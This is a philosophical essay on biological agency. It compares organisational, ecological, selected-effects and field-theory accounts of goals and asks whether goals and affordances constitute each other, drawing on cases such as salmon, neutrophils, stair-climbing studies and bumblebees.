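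McShea proposed his field theory in 2012 and later developed it with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock. In their view, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger structure, a field, that directs it. For example, a bacterium can be directed by a sugar gradient that extends well beyond it. If something knocks the bacterium off course, it is usually still inside the gradient, which can steer it back. This explains its persistence. The gradient can also steer it from many different starting points, which explains its plasticity. A field can be inside the organism too. McShea treats an animal's wants as larger structures that direct its smaller movements.

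Field theory explains well how bacteria find their way, but it doesn't fully explain why they go in one direction rather than the other. In the same light gradient, some microorganisms swim towards the light and others swim away from it, so the difference has to come from the organisms.

### Three difficult cases

The table shows what each account most naturally implies about a candle flame, a spawning salmon, and a neutrophil chasing a bacterium through the blood.

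| Account | Candle flame | Spawning salmon | Neutrophil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | No goal, if goals require regulation | Hard to explain, because spawning ends the fish's life | The goal belongs mainly to the body |
| Ecological | Probably no goal, but there is no sharp boundary | Reaching the spawning ground | Catching the bacterium |
| Selected effects | No goal | Leaving offspring | Protecting the body |
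| Field theory | At most a slight degree of direction | Set by the scent of the home river | Set by the bacterium's chemical trail |

According to *Life as Plasmas* (2026), closure distinguishes a cell from a flame. The distinction may not be that clear. A flame's heat melts wax, which climbs the wick and evaporates, and the burning vapour gives off more heat. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) classes candles and tornadoes as systems whose processes sustain one another, but whose constraints don't necessarily do so. The wick is clearly a constraint that the flame doesn't make. But a flame also produces a rising column of hot air, which draws in fresh oxygen in a steady pattern and so shapes the burning that maintains it. Whether the column is a constraint depends partly on the time scale we choose, since constraints are themselves processes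 that change slowly. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether some non-living systems have closure.

The organisational account can exclude the flame more securely by requiring adaptivity or regulation, because a flame does nothing to compensate when it is running out of wax. The ecological account has fewer grounds for excluding it. A flame recovers its shape after a puff of air, which is a little like persistence, and Fulda accepts that there will be borderline cases. The selected-effects account easily excludes it, because flames don't inherit variations that selection could favour. Field theory may include it to a small extent, because a flame keeps pointing upwards when we tilt the candle, and the Earth's gravity directs the hot gas.

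Pacific salmon are a harder case for the organisational account than Fulda's own counterexample. They stop feeding around the time they enter fresh water, swim up the river where they hatched, spawn, and soon die. In Fulda's example, an animal can have the goal of eating an insect, but it doesn't die if the insect gets away, so catching that insect isn't a condition of its existence. A defender of the account could answer that eating insects keeps the animal alive in the long run. The defender can't give a similar answer for salmon, because successfully migrating and spawning contributes to their death.

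Some organisational theorists respond by treating parents and offspring as stages of one organisation that maintains itself across generations. Spawning helps to maintain that organisation, but the goal then seems to belong to a lineage rather than to the individual fish leaping up a waterfall.

A honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder raises a similar problem. It has no offspring to continue its organisation, so the defender might say that the colony is the self-maintaining system. But Montévil and Mossio are reluctant to say this about groups of humans in which some people hunt and others cook. They don't regard such a group as a single closed system, because it presumably depends on the hunters only indirectly, with other processes coming between the hunting and anyone's upkeep. It isn't obvious why a hive, in which some bees forage and others feed the larvae, would be any different.

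A selected-effects theorist can easily explain the goals of salmon and bees. Only salmon that spawned left descendants, and a worker bee that defends the hive protects relatives who share many of its genes. The ecological account can also handle these cases, since a salmon that meets an obstacle will try another route, but it doesn't explain why salmon have a goal so harmful to them.

It is unclear whether a neutrophil's goal belongs to the cell or to the body. The cell maintains its own chemistry, which suggests that it has closure. But it depends on the body for everything it consumes, and the body depends on cells like it. Montévil and Mossio's basic rule is to ascribe closure only to the largest identifiable system of mutually dependent constraints, which in this case is the body. Under that rule, the neutrophil is a part with a function, much like an enzyme. They recognise that the rule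 is too strict for organisms that depend on each other, such as symbiotic partners, and want to draw boundaries between those too.

On Walsh's account, the neutrophil and the body can both have goals. Buskell and Currie worry that the account would also give goals to populations. Walsh defines an organism as a system that regulates and forms itself, and suggests in a footnote that it is the largest collection of such systems. They ask why that should be a single moose and not a population of moose. Selected effects better explain how a neutrophil and a hunting amoeba can have different goals although their chases look alike, because selection favoured each chase for a different result. But selected effects can still give two answers about a cell's goal, because a tumour is a population of cells in which selection favours rapid growth at the body's expense.

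Cells in bodies are probably the best case for field theory. In many early embryos, biologists can move a cell to a new position and it will develop to suit its new neighbours, because chemical signals that extend across the tissue direct it.

### Which accounts fit co-constitution?

In its basic form, the organisational account makes goals prior to affordances. Sugar is good for a bacterium because of how the bacterium is organised, and the bacterium would still need nourishment in a drop of pure water. Montévil and Mossio stress that this organisation depends on its surroundings. A cell is open to flows of energy and matter, and some of the constraints that affect it are external. But they treat these constraints as background conditions for closure, not as members of the closed set.

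Jaeger and colleagues trace goals to self-production, but they also hold that goals and affordances create one another, and there is some tension between these claims. They say that self-production provides a "lower bound" for an organism's norms, namely that the right thing to do is whatever keeps it alive. We could therefore read them as saying that the basic goal of survival comes from self-production, while more specific goals, such as reaching a particular patch of sugar, depend on affordances. That view is consistent, but it implies that the co-constitution thesis isn't true of all goals.

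The selected-effects account also makes goals prior to present affordances, because an organism's ancestral history settles its goals before it is born. Past affordances were part of that history. For example, what rivers offered earlier salmon influenced which salmon left descendants. But this is ordinary causal influence across generations rather than co-constitution. Field theory has the opposite problem because it attributes the direction of behaviour mostly to the surroundings, though it agrees with the thesis that a goal may not lie wholly inside the organism.

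Only the ecological account makes goals and affordances depend on each other, and whether it does so depends on how a goal is defined. Walsh's short definition doesn't mention affordances, but for Fulda, a state is a goal only if a system tends to reach and keep it by favouring some responses in its repertoire over others *in response to its affordances*. He then defines repertoires and affordances partly in terms of goals. This supplies the link from goals to affordances that Djedovic's definition lacks.

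It supplies the link by definition, though, and a critic could reject the definition, saying that the bacterium responds to changes in sugar concentration and that talk of affordances adds nothing. Fulda answers that glucose is the same chemical whatever lives near it, but is a nutrient only for something that can metabolise it. This is a good reason to think that whether something is a nutrient depends on the organism. But the example of the bacterium in pure water suggests that the need for nutrients doesn't depend on any being present. A defender would have to say that this need depends instead on being the kind of thing that responds to nutrients when they are present.

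### Fulda's dilemma

Fulda thinks a scientific account of agency has to show where agents fit among physical causes without already assuming agency. He thinks it also has to show that we can't explain what agents do without mentioning their goals. He argues that the organisational account does only the first and the ecological account only the second.

The organisational account can easily place agency in the physical world, because closure of constraints consists of molecules and reactions. Fulda objects that the account turns explanations by goals into causal explanations of how a system maintains itself. Suppose that swimming up a gradient helped to keep a bacterium alive. This would help explain why the bacterium still exists, but not show that it would have taken another route if the first had been blocked, or that the other route would then have been the appropriate one. Fulda adds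 that if goals are conditions of existence, failure means ceasing to exist, whereas real organisms often fail and survive in a worse state.

The ecological account relies mainly on the alternative routes for its explanation, but doesn't identify what inside the bacterium makes them possible. Its defenders are content to point out that some mechanism must do so.

Some of this criticism is too strong. We can also use causal explanations to work out what a system would have done under different conditions. We can predict from a thermostat's wiring diagram how it would respond on a colder night, and we can use a model of how a bacterium regulates its swimming in the same way. Di Paolo and Bich can also allow for degrees of failure, because an organism can regulate itself badly without dying. But it isn't obvious that a causal model can account for a response being appropriate, or being *required*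 by the goal. If biology needs those ideas, a narrower form of the dilemma remains.

Fulda's solution relies on a comparison with physics. Some things have a hidden structure that makes them what they are. For example, an atom is oxygen if and only if it has eight protons. Viscosity can instead be defined together with other large-scale properties, such as density. Honey, water and milk consist of very different molecules, but physicists can describe how all three resist flowing without mentioning the molecules. The molecules still explain how a particular liquid comes to be viscous.

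He thinks agency is like viscosity, and proposes to study it in two stages. Investigators first identify agents by how they behave, using the ecological concepts of goals, repertoires and affordances. They then look for the physical organisation that makes the behaviour possible, and closure of constraints is a likely candidate. Closure is then used to explain how agents work, and no longer to define agency.

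This view handles the salmon case well. If closure doesn't define the salmon's goals, spawning can be one of them even though it leads to the end of the fish's self-maintenance. Closure explains how the fish stays alive and has the energy to swim upstream, but it doesn't determine the fish's goal in doing so.

The solution works less well for guided missiles. A missile is persistent and plastic, but the organisational account could exclude it because a missile doesn't produce its own parts. Fulda can no longer exclude it by definition. He excludes it because its goal came from a designer, but we can't tell where a thing's goal came from by watching its behaviour. Elsewhere he says a bacterium's goals are intrinsic because they belong to the overall pattern of its interaction with its surroundings, but the missile's goal seems to belong to such a pattern too.

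The comparison with viscosity is also imperfect, because physicists can derive the viscosity of a simple gas from the motion of its molecules, but nobody has yet derived persistence and plasticity from closure of constraints. Di Paolo's and Bich's arguments suggest that they cannot be derived from closure alone. A system could replace all its parts and still respond to every situation in the same way. Regulation is therefore a better candidate for Fulda's second stage, and closure explains how a regulated system stays in existence.

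Even with that change, the two stages wouldn't explain why an organism has one goal and not another. Fulda sets natural selection aside as a separate matter, which is reasonable if he only wants to know what agency is. To explain why a salmon heads for the river where it hatched, we also need the history of earlier salmon that returned to theirs.

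## Do affordances depend on goals, or only on abilities?

The ecological account makes goals depend on affordances, if only by definition. The co-constitution thesis also requires affordances to depend on goals. Many ecological psychologists, who follow Gibson's approach to studying perception, deny that they do. They think that what the surroundings afford an animal depends on its body and abilities, not on what it is trying to do.

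### Gibson's letterbox

Gibson developed his idea partly in opposition to the Gestalt psychologists. One of them, Kurt Koffka, wrote in 1935 that a letterbox attracts people only when they have a letter to post. He called this attraction the letterbox's "demand character". It changes with a person's needs while the box stays the same, so Koffka concluded that it belonged to the letterbox as the person experiences it, not to the physical letterbox.

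Gibson replied that there is only one letterbox, and that it affords posting whether or not the person looking at it has a letter. Someone with a letter may feel drawn to it for a while, but Gibson thought we shouldn't confuse this attraction with the affordance. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, makes the same point about an apple, which affords eating whatever the needs of the person who sees it. This view fits Gibson's theory of perception, in which the light reaching the eye carries information about what things afford, because an apple reflects the same light whether or not the person looking at it is hungry.

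The letterbox's affordance does depend on some people's goals, though not on the passer-by's. Gibson says the box affords posting to "a letter-writing human in a community with a postal system". If postal workers stopped collecting letters, it would no longer afford posting, even though its shape and position would be the same.

Gibson held that a letterbox affords posting even to someone who has no letter to post. This counts against the view that affordances depend on an organism's current goal. But Jaeger and colleagues relate affordances to all the goals that an organism may take up. Someone with no letter today may want to post one tomorrow, so this view is compatible with Gibson's claim.

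The two views differ on things that an animal can do but that make no difference to any goal it could have. Gibson notes that some of the substances an animal can swallow nourish it, some poison it and some are neutral. For him, a neutral substance still affords swallowing. Walsh and Jaeger count something as an affordance because it helps or hinders an organism in reaching a goal, so for them swallowing the neutral substance would be merely a physical possibility.

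Gibson does allow some value into affordances, since he says that every substance and surface has some affordance for benefit or injury to someone. He wants to tie benefit and injury to biological facts, which don't vary with the animal's mood, rather than to pleasure or pain. An animal may enjoy eating something that harms it. But a chemist could describe how a poison stops an animal's heart without saying that this is bad for the animal. On the organisational account, stopping the heart is bad for the animal because it ends the self-maintenance that gives the animal its basic goal. Gibson could accept this and still deny that affordances change whenever the animal switches tasks.

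### Where is an affordance?

Later ecological psychologists disagreed about what kind of thing an affordance is. Michael Turvey defined affordances as dispositional properties of the environment. Salt is soluble even in a dry jar, and it dissolves when it is put in water. On Turvey's view, a staircase is likewise climbable when nobody is near it, and this disposition can manifest when someone with a suitable body arrives.

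The comparison between climbability and solubility is imperfect, because salt dissolves whenever it meets enough water, whereas people often walk past stairs. We could add that a person climbs only if she wants to go up. Her goal would then help to explain when she climbs the stairs, but they would still be climbable without it.

In *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003), Thomas Stoffregen argued that affordances belong to the animal and its environment taken together, and that it is a mistake to treat them as dispositions of the environment. Being a good fit, for example, is a property of a foot and a shoe as a pair, not of either one.

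In the same year, Anthony Chemero argued that affordances are relations between an animal's abilities and features of a situation, rather than properties. According to Maiese (2021), in *Enactivism, the Field of Affordances, and Mental Disorder*, Chemero thinks such a relation can hold when no animals are around, as long as an animal with the right ability exists somewhere. Gibson was more permissive, since he thought the environment might contain offerings that no animal had yet taken advantage of, and so empty niches. This is close to the view of the kiwi's niche that Walsh rejects.

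In 2014, Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein revised Chemero's definition to relate affordances to the abilities available in a "form of life", meaning the regular ways in which a kind of animal does things. In humans, these include customs as well as bodily skills. Their definition explains why a letterbox affords posting even to someone with nothing to post, because posting letters is a practice that the person's community keeps up.

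These definitions disagree about where affordances are located, but none of them mentions what the animal is currently trying to do. Chemero, Rietveld and Kiverstein do mention abilities, so affordances as they define them may still depend on goals if we can't say what an ability is without mentioning goals.

### Stairs and narrow gaps

The best-known measurements of affordances concern stair climbing. In *Perceiving affordances*, Warren (1984) reported three experiments in which he varied step height relative to people's leg length. A biomechanical model predicted which steps people would see as too high to climb. Warren also measured how much energy people used in climbing, and the step height that required the least energy predicted which stairs they preferred by sight.

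According to OUHSC's *Climbability*, which summarises the study, people's judgements changed when the riser height reached 88 per cent of their leg length. Warren calculated leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height. At this ratio, someone with 75-centimetre legs would see 66 centimetres as the limit, and someone with 95-centimetre legs about 84. A 75-centimetre riser would therefore look climbable to the second person but not to the first.

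Whether someone can step up at all depends on the step and her body, but which height is best also depends on what she wants. Warren's participants preferred stairs that saved energy, whereas someone training for a mountain race might prefer harder ones. The energy she uses at each height depends on her body and the stairs, but the height that takes the least energy is best only if she has a goal such as saving energy.

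Even the upper limit applies only to stepping up. A person can climb onto a much higher wall by using her hands, so a riser that doesn't afford stepping up may still afford getting to the top. An investigator has to decide what counts as success before knowing which limit to measure.

Researchers measure different kinds of limit, and Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that definitions vary greatly, which makes studies hard to compare. Some researchers look for the smallest doorway a person can get through, and others for the highest barrier that makes a person duck. Someone may duck under a barrier that would have cleared her head by a centimetre because she doesn't want to risk hitting it, so the height at which she ducks can reflect her caution as well as her size.

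Insects also adjust their behaviour to their body size. Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, studied bumblebees because workers from the same colony differ considerably in size. They trained foraging bees to fly through a tunnel 1.6 metres long and 30 centimetres wide, and observed how they passed through gaps in it. The bees flew straight through gaps that were wide relative to their wingspan, but turned and flew sideways through narrow ones. According to the Combes Lab, whose head co-authored the study, the bees precisely matched the angle of their turn to their wingspan relative to the gap.

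Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, compares this with people turning their shoulders to get through a narrow opening. Turning helps a bumblebee because her body is only half as long as her wingspan. For example, a bee with a 28-millimetre wingspan would hit the edges of a 25-millimetre gap if she flew straight through, but she could fit sideways because her body would be only about 14 millimetres long. Warren also worked on the bumblebee study, so the researchers overlap even though the two sets of results come from very different animals.

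*Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* describes how a bumblebee slows down before a gap that seems too narrow and flies from side to side in front of it, rather than simply bumping into the edges and correcting herself. As she moves, nearby edges shift faster across her field of view than distant surfaces, which gives her information about the gap and the space behind it.

Both studies provide good evidence that affordances scale with the body. They leave open whether affordances also depend on goals, because neither varied an animal's goal while keeping its body the same. Warren's participants judged stairs as things to climb, and the bees were foragers on a flight path they had learned.

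Varying the goal might not settle the matter either. Suppose hungry bees attempted narrower gaps than well-fed bees of the same size. A follower of Gibson would say that hunger made the bees take more risks but didn't change what each gap afforded. A follower of Walsh could say that the narrow gap had become an opportunity for the hungry bees. Both could accept all the measurements, but they would disagree about whether "affordance" should refer to what an animal can do or to what would help it.

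A bee that turns by different amounts to get safely through different gaps shows plasticity. This is evidence that she has a goal, but not that the width of the gap relative to her wings depends on her having one.

### Opportunities and invitations

One way to reconcile Gibson with Koffka is to distinguish affordances from invitations. Rob Withagen and colleagues proposed in 2012 that some affordances also attract or repel an animal. Rietveld and Kiverstein similarly separate the *landscape* of affordances, everything the surroundings make possible for a given kind of animal, from the *field*, the smaller set that an individual responds to in a particular situation. An affordance enters the field when it becomes relevant to the individual's changing concerns, and the individual's body then gets ready to act on it.

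On this view, the letterbox is in the landscape of everybody in a community with a postal system, and it is in the field of someone walking past with a letter to post. Gibson was right that the affordance doesn't depend on her need to post the letter, and Koffka was right that the invitation does. An animal's abilities determine what it can do, while its goals help determine what it feels drawn to do. I think most ecological psychologists could accept this without giving up anything important.

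Invitations depend on more than goals. Segundo-Ortin reports that Withagen and colleagues also cite the animal's abilities, the evolution of its species, its own past and, in humans, culture. Invitations can conflict with goals. A large handle may invite someone to pull a door that opens only when pushed, although he only wants to get through.

If the reconciliation is right, a defender could restate the co-constitution thesis as the claim that agency, goals and *inviting* affordances exist only through one another. This would make the dependence on goals much easier to accept, but it would also narrow the thesis. Withagen and colleagues hold that an affordance can invite an agent only if the agent perceives it. A toxin that a bacterium can't detect may kill it without repelling it, so the restated thesis would leave out some of the most important effects that surroundings can have on an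 organism. The thesis would also be less original, since Koffka already thought that needs affect what attracts people.

Segundo-Ortin also objects that only an animal already exploring its surroundings and directing its attention can perceive an invitation, so invitations presuppose agency and can't explain it. A defender of co-constitution may accept that invitations presuppose agency, because she holds that neither comes first, but she then has to show that agency also depends on invitations. Withagen and colleagues describe agency as the capacity to modulate how strongly each invitation influences one's behaviour. An animal that couldn't be invited to act would have nothing to modulate, so it wouldn't be an agent in their sense. Agency then does depend on invitations, but again this follows from how agency is defined.

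The ecological psychologist Edward Reed connected goals with affordances differently. He thought an intention can emerge only when an animal has several affordances to choose between. Each affordance has its own cycle of perception and action, and the cycles compete until one prevails. For Reed, an intention is a pattern in how the animal organises its behaviour, not a mental state that causes the behaviour. His theory makes intentions depend on affordances without making affordances depend on intentions, so it supports only half of the co-constitution thesis. Segundo-Ortin also objects that Reed doesn't explain what determines which cycle prevails.

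### What abilities are for

A defender of the thesis can instead challenge the contrast between abilities and goals. Someone climbing an uneven staircase lifts her foot higher for some steps than for others, shifts her weight, and grabs the rail if she stumbles. Different sequences of movements count as exercising the same ability to climb stairs because they all get her to the top. Her climbing therefore shows the persistence and plasticity by which we recognise a goal. If affordances depend on abilities, and an ability is a capacity to reach a certain kind of goal, then affordances depend on the goals that an organism is capable of pursuing.

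The argument works particularly well for hiding. A rabbit that runs into a hole is hiding only if the hole helps keep it away from predators. The same movements could instead take it to its young. Gibson observes that a good hiding place for one's body isn't necessarily a good one for a treasure. We can't tell whether a place affords hiding until we know what someone would be hiding, and from whom.

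On this reply, affordances don't depend on current goals. A hole affords hiding to a rabbit that is quietly feeding, because the rabbit could set out to hide. This view is close to that of Jaeger and colleagues, and compatible with what Gibson said about the letterbox.

But this reply doesn't cover everything that surroundings afford. A cliff affords falling to a horse, which needs no ability to fall, so any dependence on goals would have to come from the harm that the fall does. The reply may also prove too little. Some people can wiggle their ears, for example, and it is hard to say what this ability is for. A defender could answer that wiggling one's ears is a goal for anyone who tries to do it. But if every action that an animal can perform counts as a possible goal, saying that affordances depend on possible goals adds very little to saying that they depend on abilities.

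To avoid this, she needs an independent reason for treating some results as goals and others as mere effects. A cow may regularly crush beetles as it walks, but crushing beetles isn't one of its goals. Persistence and plasticity provide part of that reason, because the cow doesn't change its path when a beetle moves out of the way. They help less with an ability like ear-wiggling, which someone may have for years without using.

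### Affordances as functions

The organisational account offers a different standard, namely what keeps an organism going. Saborido and Heras-Escribano (2023), in *Affordances and organizational functions*, use it to explain how affordances matter to an individual organism, and not only how its ancestors evolved to perceive them. They begin with three conditions under which a trait has a function:

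- The trait contributes to maintaining the organisation of a system.
- The organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
- The system has closure of constraints.

The heart supplies the body's cells with nutrients, and the body in turn builds and maintains the heart. Saborido and Heras-Escribano argue that affordances can have functions in the same sense as the heart does, if we take the self-maintaining system to include the organism's environment as well as its body. A hole that shelters a rabbit helps keep the rabbit alive. The rabbit can dig more holes, its droppings add nutrients to the soil, and its offspring inherit the burrow.

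An obvious objection is that organisms don't produce most of what they use. A rabbit makes its burrow, but it doesn't make a crevice in a rock, and many animals eat plants they did nothing to grow. This seems to violate the second condition. Saborido and Heras-Escribano answer that the organism doesn't have to produce the plant, because what matters is the plant's edibility, which exists only within the system that the organism and its environment form together. The plant wouldn't be edible if no organism could eat it.

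This answer stretches the meaning of "produce". A body builds a heart out of materials, over time and using energy, whereas a plant becomes edible to a new kind of animal as soon as that animal exists, without the animal doing anything to it. If that counted as production, the Sun would seem to meet the second condition too. It warms lizards, and its capacity to do so exists only in relation to them, but no lizard helps to maintain the Sun. Montévil and Mossio avoid this result by treating things like the Sun only as background conditions.

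Harmful affordances cause another difficulty. A cliff affords falling, but this doesn't help to maintain a horse, so the affordance can't have a function by the first condition. *Perceiving* the cliff edge does help, because it lets the horse avoid a fall. Saborido and Heras-Escribano sometimes say that affordances have functions and sometimes that the capacity to perceive them does. The second claim is easier to defend, and it covers dangers as well as opportunities. But it assigns the function to the animal's perception, which is much more ordinary than claiming that the environment is part of the animal's organisation.

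Their proposal still supports the thesis in a way that bodily measurements can't, because if self-maintenance is an organism's basic goal, then nutrition and poisoning depend on that goal, whatever the organism is doing at the moment. The connection is much weaker for the letterbox, since people rarely need to post letters to stay alive.

Bacteria may be the best case for the proposal, because their needs and abilities both depend directly on their metabolism. Saborido and Heras-Escribano cite a 2012 computer model by Matthew Egbert and colleagues that imitates how *E. coli* swims towards chemicals. In the model, the rotation of the flagella depends on the concentration of a substance that the cell's metabolism produces. Changes in metabolism can therefore improve the cell's behaviour, and its behaviour can help new metabolic pathways become established. If such a cell became able to digest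 a new sugar, it might also start swimming towards it, without any separate change to how it steers.

In such a cell, a single change in metabolism could alter both what the cell can use and what it tends to reach. The two are still distinct, because a bacterium could gain an enzyme for digesting a sugar and have no tendency to swim towards it. The sugar would still nourish the bacterium if it drifted into some.

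## Is this co-constitution, or ordinary causes acting in both directions?

A change in a bacterium's metabolism can alter both what the cell can do with a sugar and which states the cell tends to reach. Perhaps this affordance and this goal are each part of what the other is, as the co-constitution thesis implies. But the metabolic change may have altered each separately, or it may have altered one, which then altered the other.

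The thesis has at least four possible readings, and its defenders don't always say which one they mean.

| Reading | What would make it true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional: "agency", "goal" and "affordance" get their meanings from one another | Nobody can explain any of the terms without using the others | A workable definition of one term that leaves the others out |
| Causal: agency, goals and affordances change one another over time | A change in any of them leads to later changes in the others | One of them that stays the same however much the others change |
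| Constitutive: each is part of what the others are at any moment | A change in one is already a change in another, with no process in between | One that could be exactly as it is if another were missing |
| Historical: they came into existence together | None of them ever existed before the others | Goals that existed before agency, or affordances that existed before agents |

Evidence for one reading needn't support the others. Twins come into existence together, for example, but neither is part of what the other is.

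### Causing and constituting

Anna and Ben live in adjoining flats. Anna turns up her music, Ben bangs on the wall, and Anna turns the music up further. Each affects the other, but every effect takes time and has to travel through the wall, so a thicker wall would prevent it.

Anna is also Ben's neighbour. Suppose Ben moves away while she is on holiday. She stops being his neighbour at once, even though no effect of his move has reached her. Ben's living next door was part of what it is for her to be his neighbour, rather than a cause of it.

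Anna and Ben's quarrel is a case of reciprocal causation, while their being neighbours is a case of mutual constitution, since neither can be the other's neighbour alone. But Anna would still exist if Ben had never been born. She just wouldn't be his neighbour. The co-constitution thesis needs the same distinction. A sugar may be an opportunity only if something can use it, but the sugar itself doesn't depend on there being such a thing.

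The distinction also applies inside an animal. *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* (2025) uses the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. The touch causes this movement, but the muscle contractions that carry the worm backwards are part of the movement, not an earlier event that causes it.

The two relations can be hard to tell apart by experiment, because in both cases changing one thing changes the other. If a biologist altered an animal's goals and its affordances then changed, she would still have to find out whether some process had carried the effect from one to the other. A delay between the changes would suggest that one caused the other, as would a way of blocking the effect, like the thicker wall.

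### Lewontin's equations

Lewontin's argument that organisms shape their own conditions of life is the usual starting point for claims of co-constitution, but its mathematical form is causal. The picture he opposed has two equations:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

*O* is the state of the organism and *E* the state of its environment, and each equation gives the rate at which one of them changes. In this picture the organism's changes depend on both, while the environment changes for reasons of its own. Lewontin replaced the second equation with

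dE/dt = g(O, E)

so that changes in the environment also depend on the organism. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* describes how he and Richard Levins used coupled equations of this kind in *The Dialectical Biologist*.

*O* and *E* remain separate variables in the new equations, and we can choose a starting value for either one and ask what would happen if the other were different. The equations therefore describe two things that affect each other, without implying that either is part of what the other is. Haddad's *The Scope of Reciprocal Causation* quotes a matching definition of reciprocal causation from the biologist Kevin Laland and colleagues: one process causes another, and the second subsequently causes the first. It also quotes Lewontin's remark that genes, organisms and environments "can be both causes and effects".

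Organisms and their surroundings do affect each other in this way. According to *Is Another kind of Biologization Possible?*, earthworms are poorly suited to life in topsoil because their skin has to stay warm and moist. They produce vegetable mould, which makes the soil suit them better, and their offspring inherit the improved soil. Haddad reports that even critics who see no need to extend standard evolutionary theory accept reciprocal causation, and point out that the theory already covers cases of it such as co-evolution.

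The causal reading therefore has good evidence only for the part of its claim that isn't distinctive. The earthworm changes its soil, and the soil changes how well worms with different skins survive, but neither effect is a change in what the worm is trying to do. The more distinctive claim, that altered surroundings change an organism's goals, has the least evidence.

Some people proposed a relation stronger than feedback well before Lewontin. The physiologist John Scott Haldane wrote in 1884 that organism and surroundings stand "not in the relation of cause and effect, but in that of reciprocity". Baedke (2025), in *The Organism*, argues that biologists have repeatedly observed that organisms and environments affect each other and concluded that the two are inseparable. He thinks the conclusion doesn't follow, and the equations support him.

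### Can the environment still explain the organism?

Buskell and Currie borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between internal and external explanations. An internal explanation appeals to what the organism is like. For instance, there are no six-limbed vertebrates such as dragons because the vertebrate body plan doesn't include that option. An external explanation appeals to the organism's surroundings, as when we cite conditions that favoured flight to explain why wings evolved.

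According to *What is the extension of the extended mind?*, Lewontin's view is that an organism constructs its environment when it changes outside conditions in a way that we have to mention to explain the organism's own nature and success. This view seems to threaten external explanations, because it may seem odd to explain an organism by an environment that is partly its own work.

Godfrey-Smith's distinction suggests a way to defend external explanation. An organism can affect which facts about its surroundings matter to it, and those facts can still explain what happens to it. *Anolis* lizards, for example, avoid harsh cold by moving to warmer places. The lizard moves without changing the temperature of its surroundings, and the temperature of the new place explains why its body warms up. *How Individualized Niches Arise* recommends calling this "niche choice" and keeping "niche construction"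 for cases in which organisms change their surroundings. It uses "niche conformance" for cases in which organisms change themselves in response to their surroundings.

Meadow voles are a more difficult case. Baedke recounts that a pregnant vole alters the hormonal signals to her young as day length changes, and that pups born in autumn grow thicker coats than those born in summer. The biologist Sonia Sultan uses the example to question the boundary between organism and environment, because the coat changes how the pup experiences its surroundings. But if two pups with different coats spent the same freezing night outside, the air would be equally cold for both. If only the thin-coated pup died, the cold would help explain its death, although a complete explanation would also include the difference in their coats.

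The voles also show how constitution and causation can occur together. Growing a thick coat takes time and depends on hormones, so the length of the day causes the coat. Once the pup has the coat, nothing more has to happen for freezing air to be less dangerous to it, so the coat's thickness partly constitutes that lower danger.

In *Environment as Abstraction*, Walsh (2022) argues that the same external environment is compatible with different affordances for an organism. He also holds that adaptation is a response to affordances, so in his view the environment, as biologists usually conceive of it, can't adequately explain adaptations or even determine which traits count as adaptations. He concludes that the environment in evolutionary models is an abstraction, not a discrete cause.

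The premise about underdetermination is convincing, since the width of a gap doesn't by itself determine whether a bumblebee can fly straight through it. But this shows only that affordances depend on something besides the surroundings, which could be the bee's wingspan. The gap's width can still be a cause. If the bee hits the edge, the gap's width is one cause of the collision and her wingspan is another.

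Walsh may be right that "the environment" is an abstraction. An average temperature is also an abstraction, and animals freeze because of the cold on particular nights, not because of the average. That cold can be a cause outside the animal whether or not there is a single thing called the environment.

### Unrolling the loop

*Unknotting reciprocal causation between organism and environment* (Baedke, Fábregas‑Tejeda and Prieto, 2021) offers a model that keeps organisms and environments distinct even when each is constantly changing the other. Baedke explains in a later book that a loop diagram makes the two look inseparable because it leaves out time. The model therefore places successive states of the organism in one row (O₁, O₂, O₃) and those of its environment in another (E₁, E₂, E₃). Arrows lead from each state to the next state of both the organism and the environment.

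One of the book's examples is a coral reef. Corals secrete calcium carbonate skeletons that build up into a reef, so the corals (O₁) affect the environment (E₂). Seaweeds and sponges settle on the reef and compete with the corals for space, light or food, so the environment (E₂) in turn affects the corals (O₃). The corals may then alter the reef again. Each step is ordinary causation, and a biologist can study one step without studying them all.

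The other example is the microbes that colonise a young grazing animal's rumen (a chamber of its stomach) and release compounds that make the rumen grow. The larger rumen supports more microbes, and the animal becomes able to live on plants. Some biologists treat the animal and its microbes as one unit. Baedke points out that, on this view, the rumen is no longer part of anyone's environment, so we can't describe how the microbes constructed it. To describe that construction, we have to treat the microbes as organisms and the rumen as their surroundings.

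This is a strong argument against inferring constitution from feedback, but it doesn't refute the constitutive reading. The arrows all lead forward in time. They show how O₁ affects E₂, but not whether we can describe E₁ without mentioning O₁. We can if E₁ is a list of temperatures and chemical concentrations, but not if it is a list of affordances, because what the surroundings afford depends at least on the organism's body and abilities.

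Heras-Escribano and De Pinedo-García say that the environment acts on organisms only after those organisms have modified it. They conclude that organisms' actions are constitutive of the environment's identity, and that this makes the relation symmetrical. But being altered by something is different from being partly made up of it. When people wear a path across a field, their walking causes a groove in the grass, which may still be there after all of them have died. The groove's being a path does depend on there being someone who could walk along it, but this would be just as true if a flood had made the groove.

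Baedke revives another objection, which the biochemist Joseph Needham made in 1936. If organism and environment form one inseparable system, we still have to say where that system ends. A bacterium's surroundings include the sugar beside it and, much further away, the Moon. A defender of co-constitution could include only what bears on the organism's goals, but she would then have to identify the organism and its goals to draw the boundary. A better reply is that co-constitution does not require organism and environment to merge, just as Anna and Ben remain two people when they are neighbours.

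### Are the definitions circular?

The definitional reading is open to the objection that the whole theory is circular. The table combines slightly simplified versions of Fulda's definition of a goal and Djedovic's definitions of an affordance and an agent.

| Term | Definition | Other terms it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A state that a system tends to reach and keep by favouring some responses over others in response to its affordances | Affordance |
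| Affordance | What the surroundings offer a system, given its goals and what it can do | Goal |
| Agency | The capacity to pursue goals by favouring some actions over others as affordances change | Goal, affordance |

We can't tell whether reaching the sugar is a goal without knowing whether the bacterium is responding to affordances, and we can't tell what its affordances are without knowing its goals. Agency is part of this circle only if we define affordances as what the surroundings offer an *agent*, as Djedovic himself does, because it doesn't otherwise appear in the definitions of goals and affordances.

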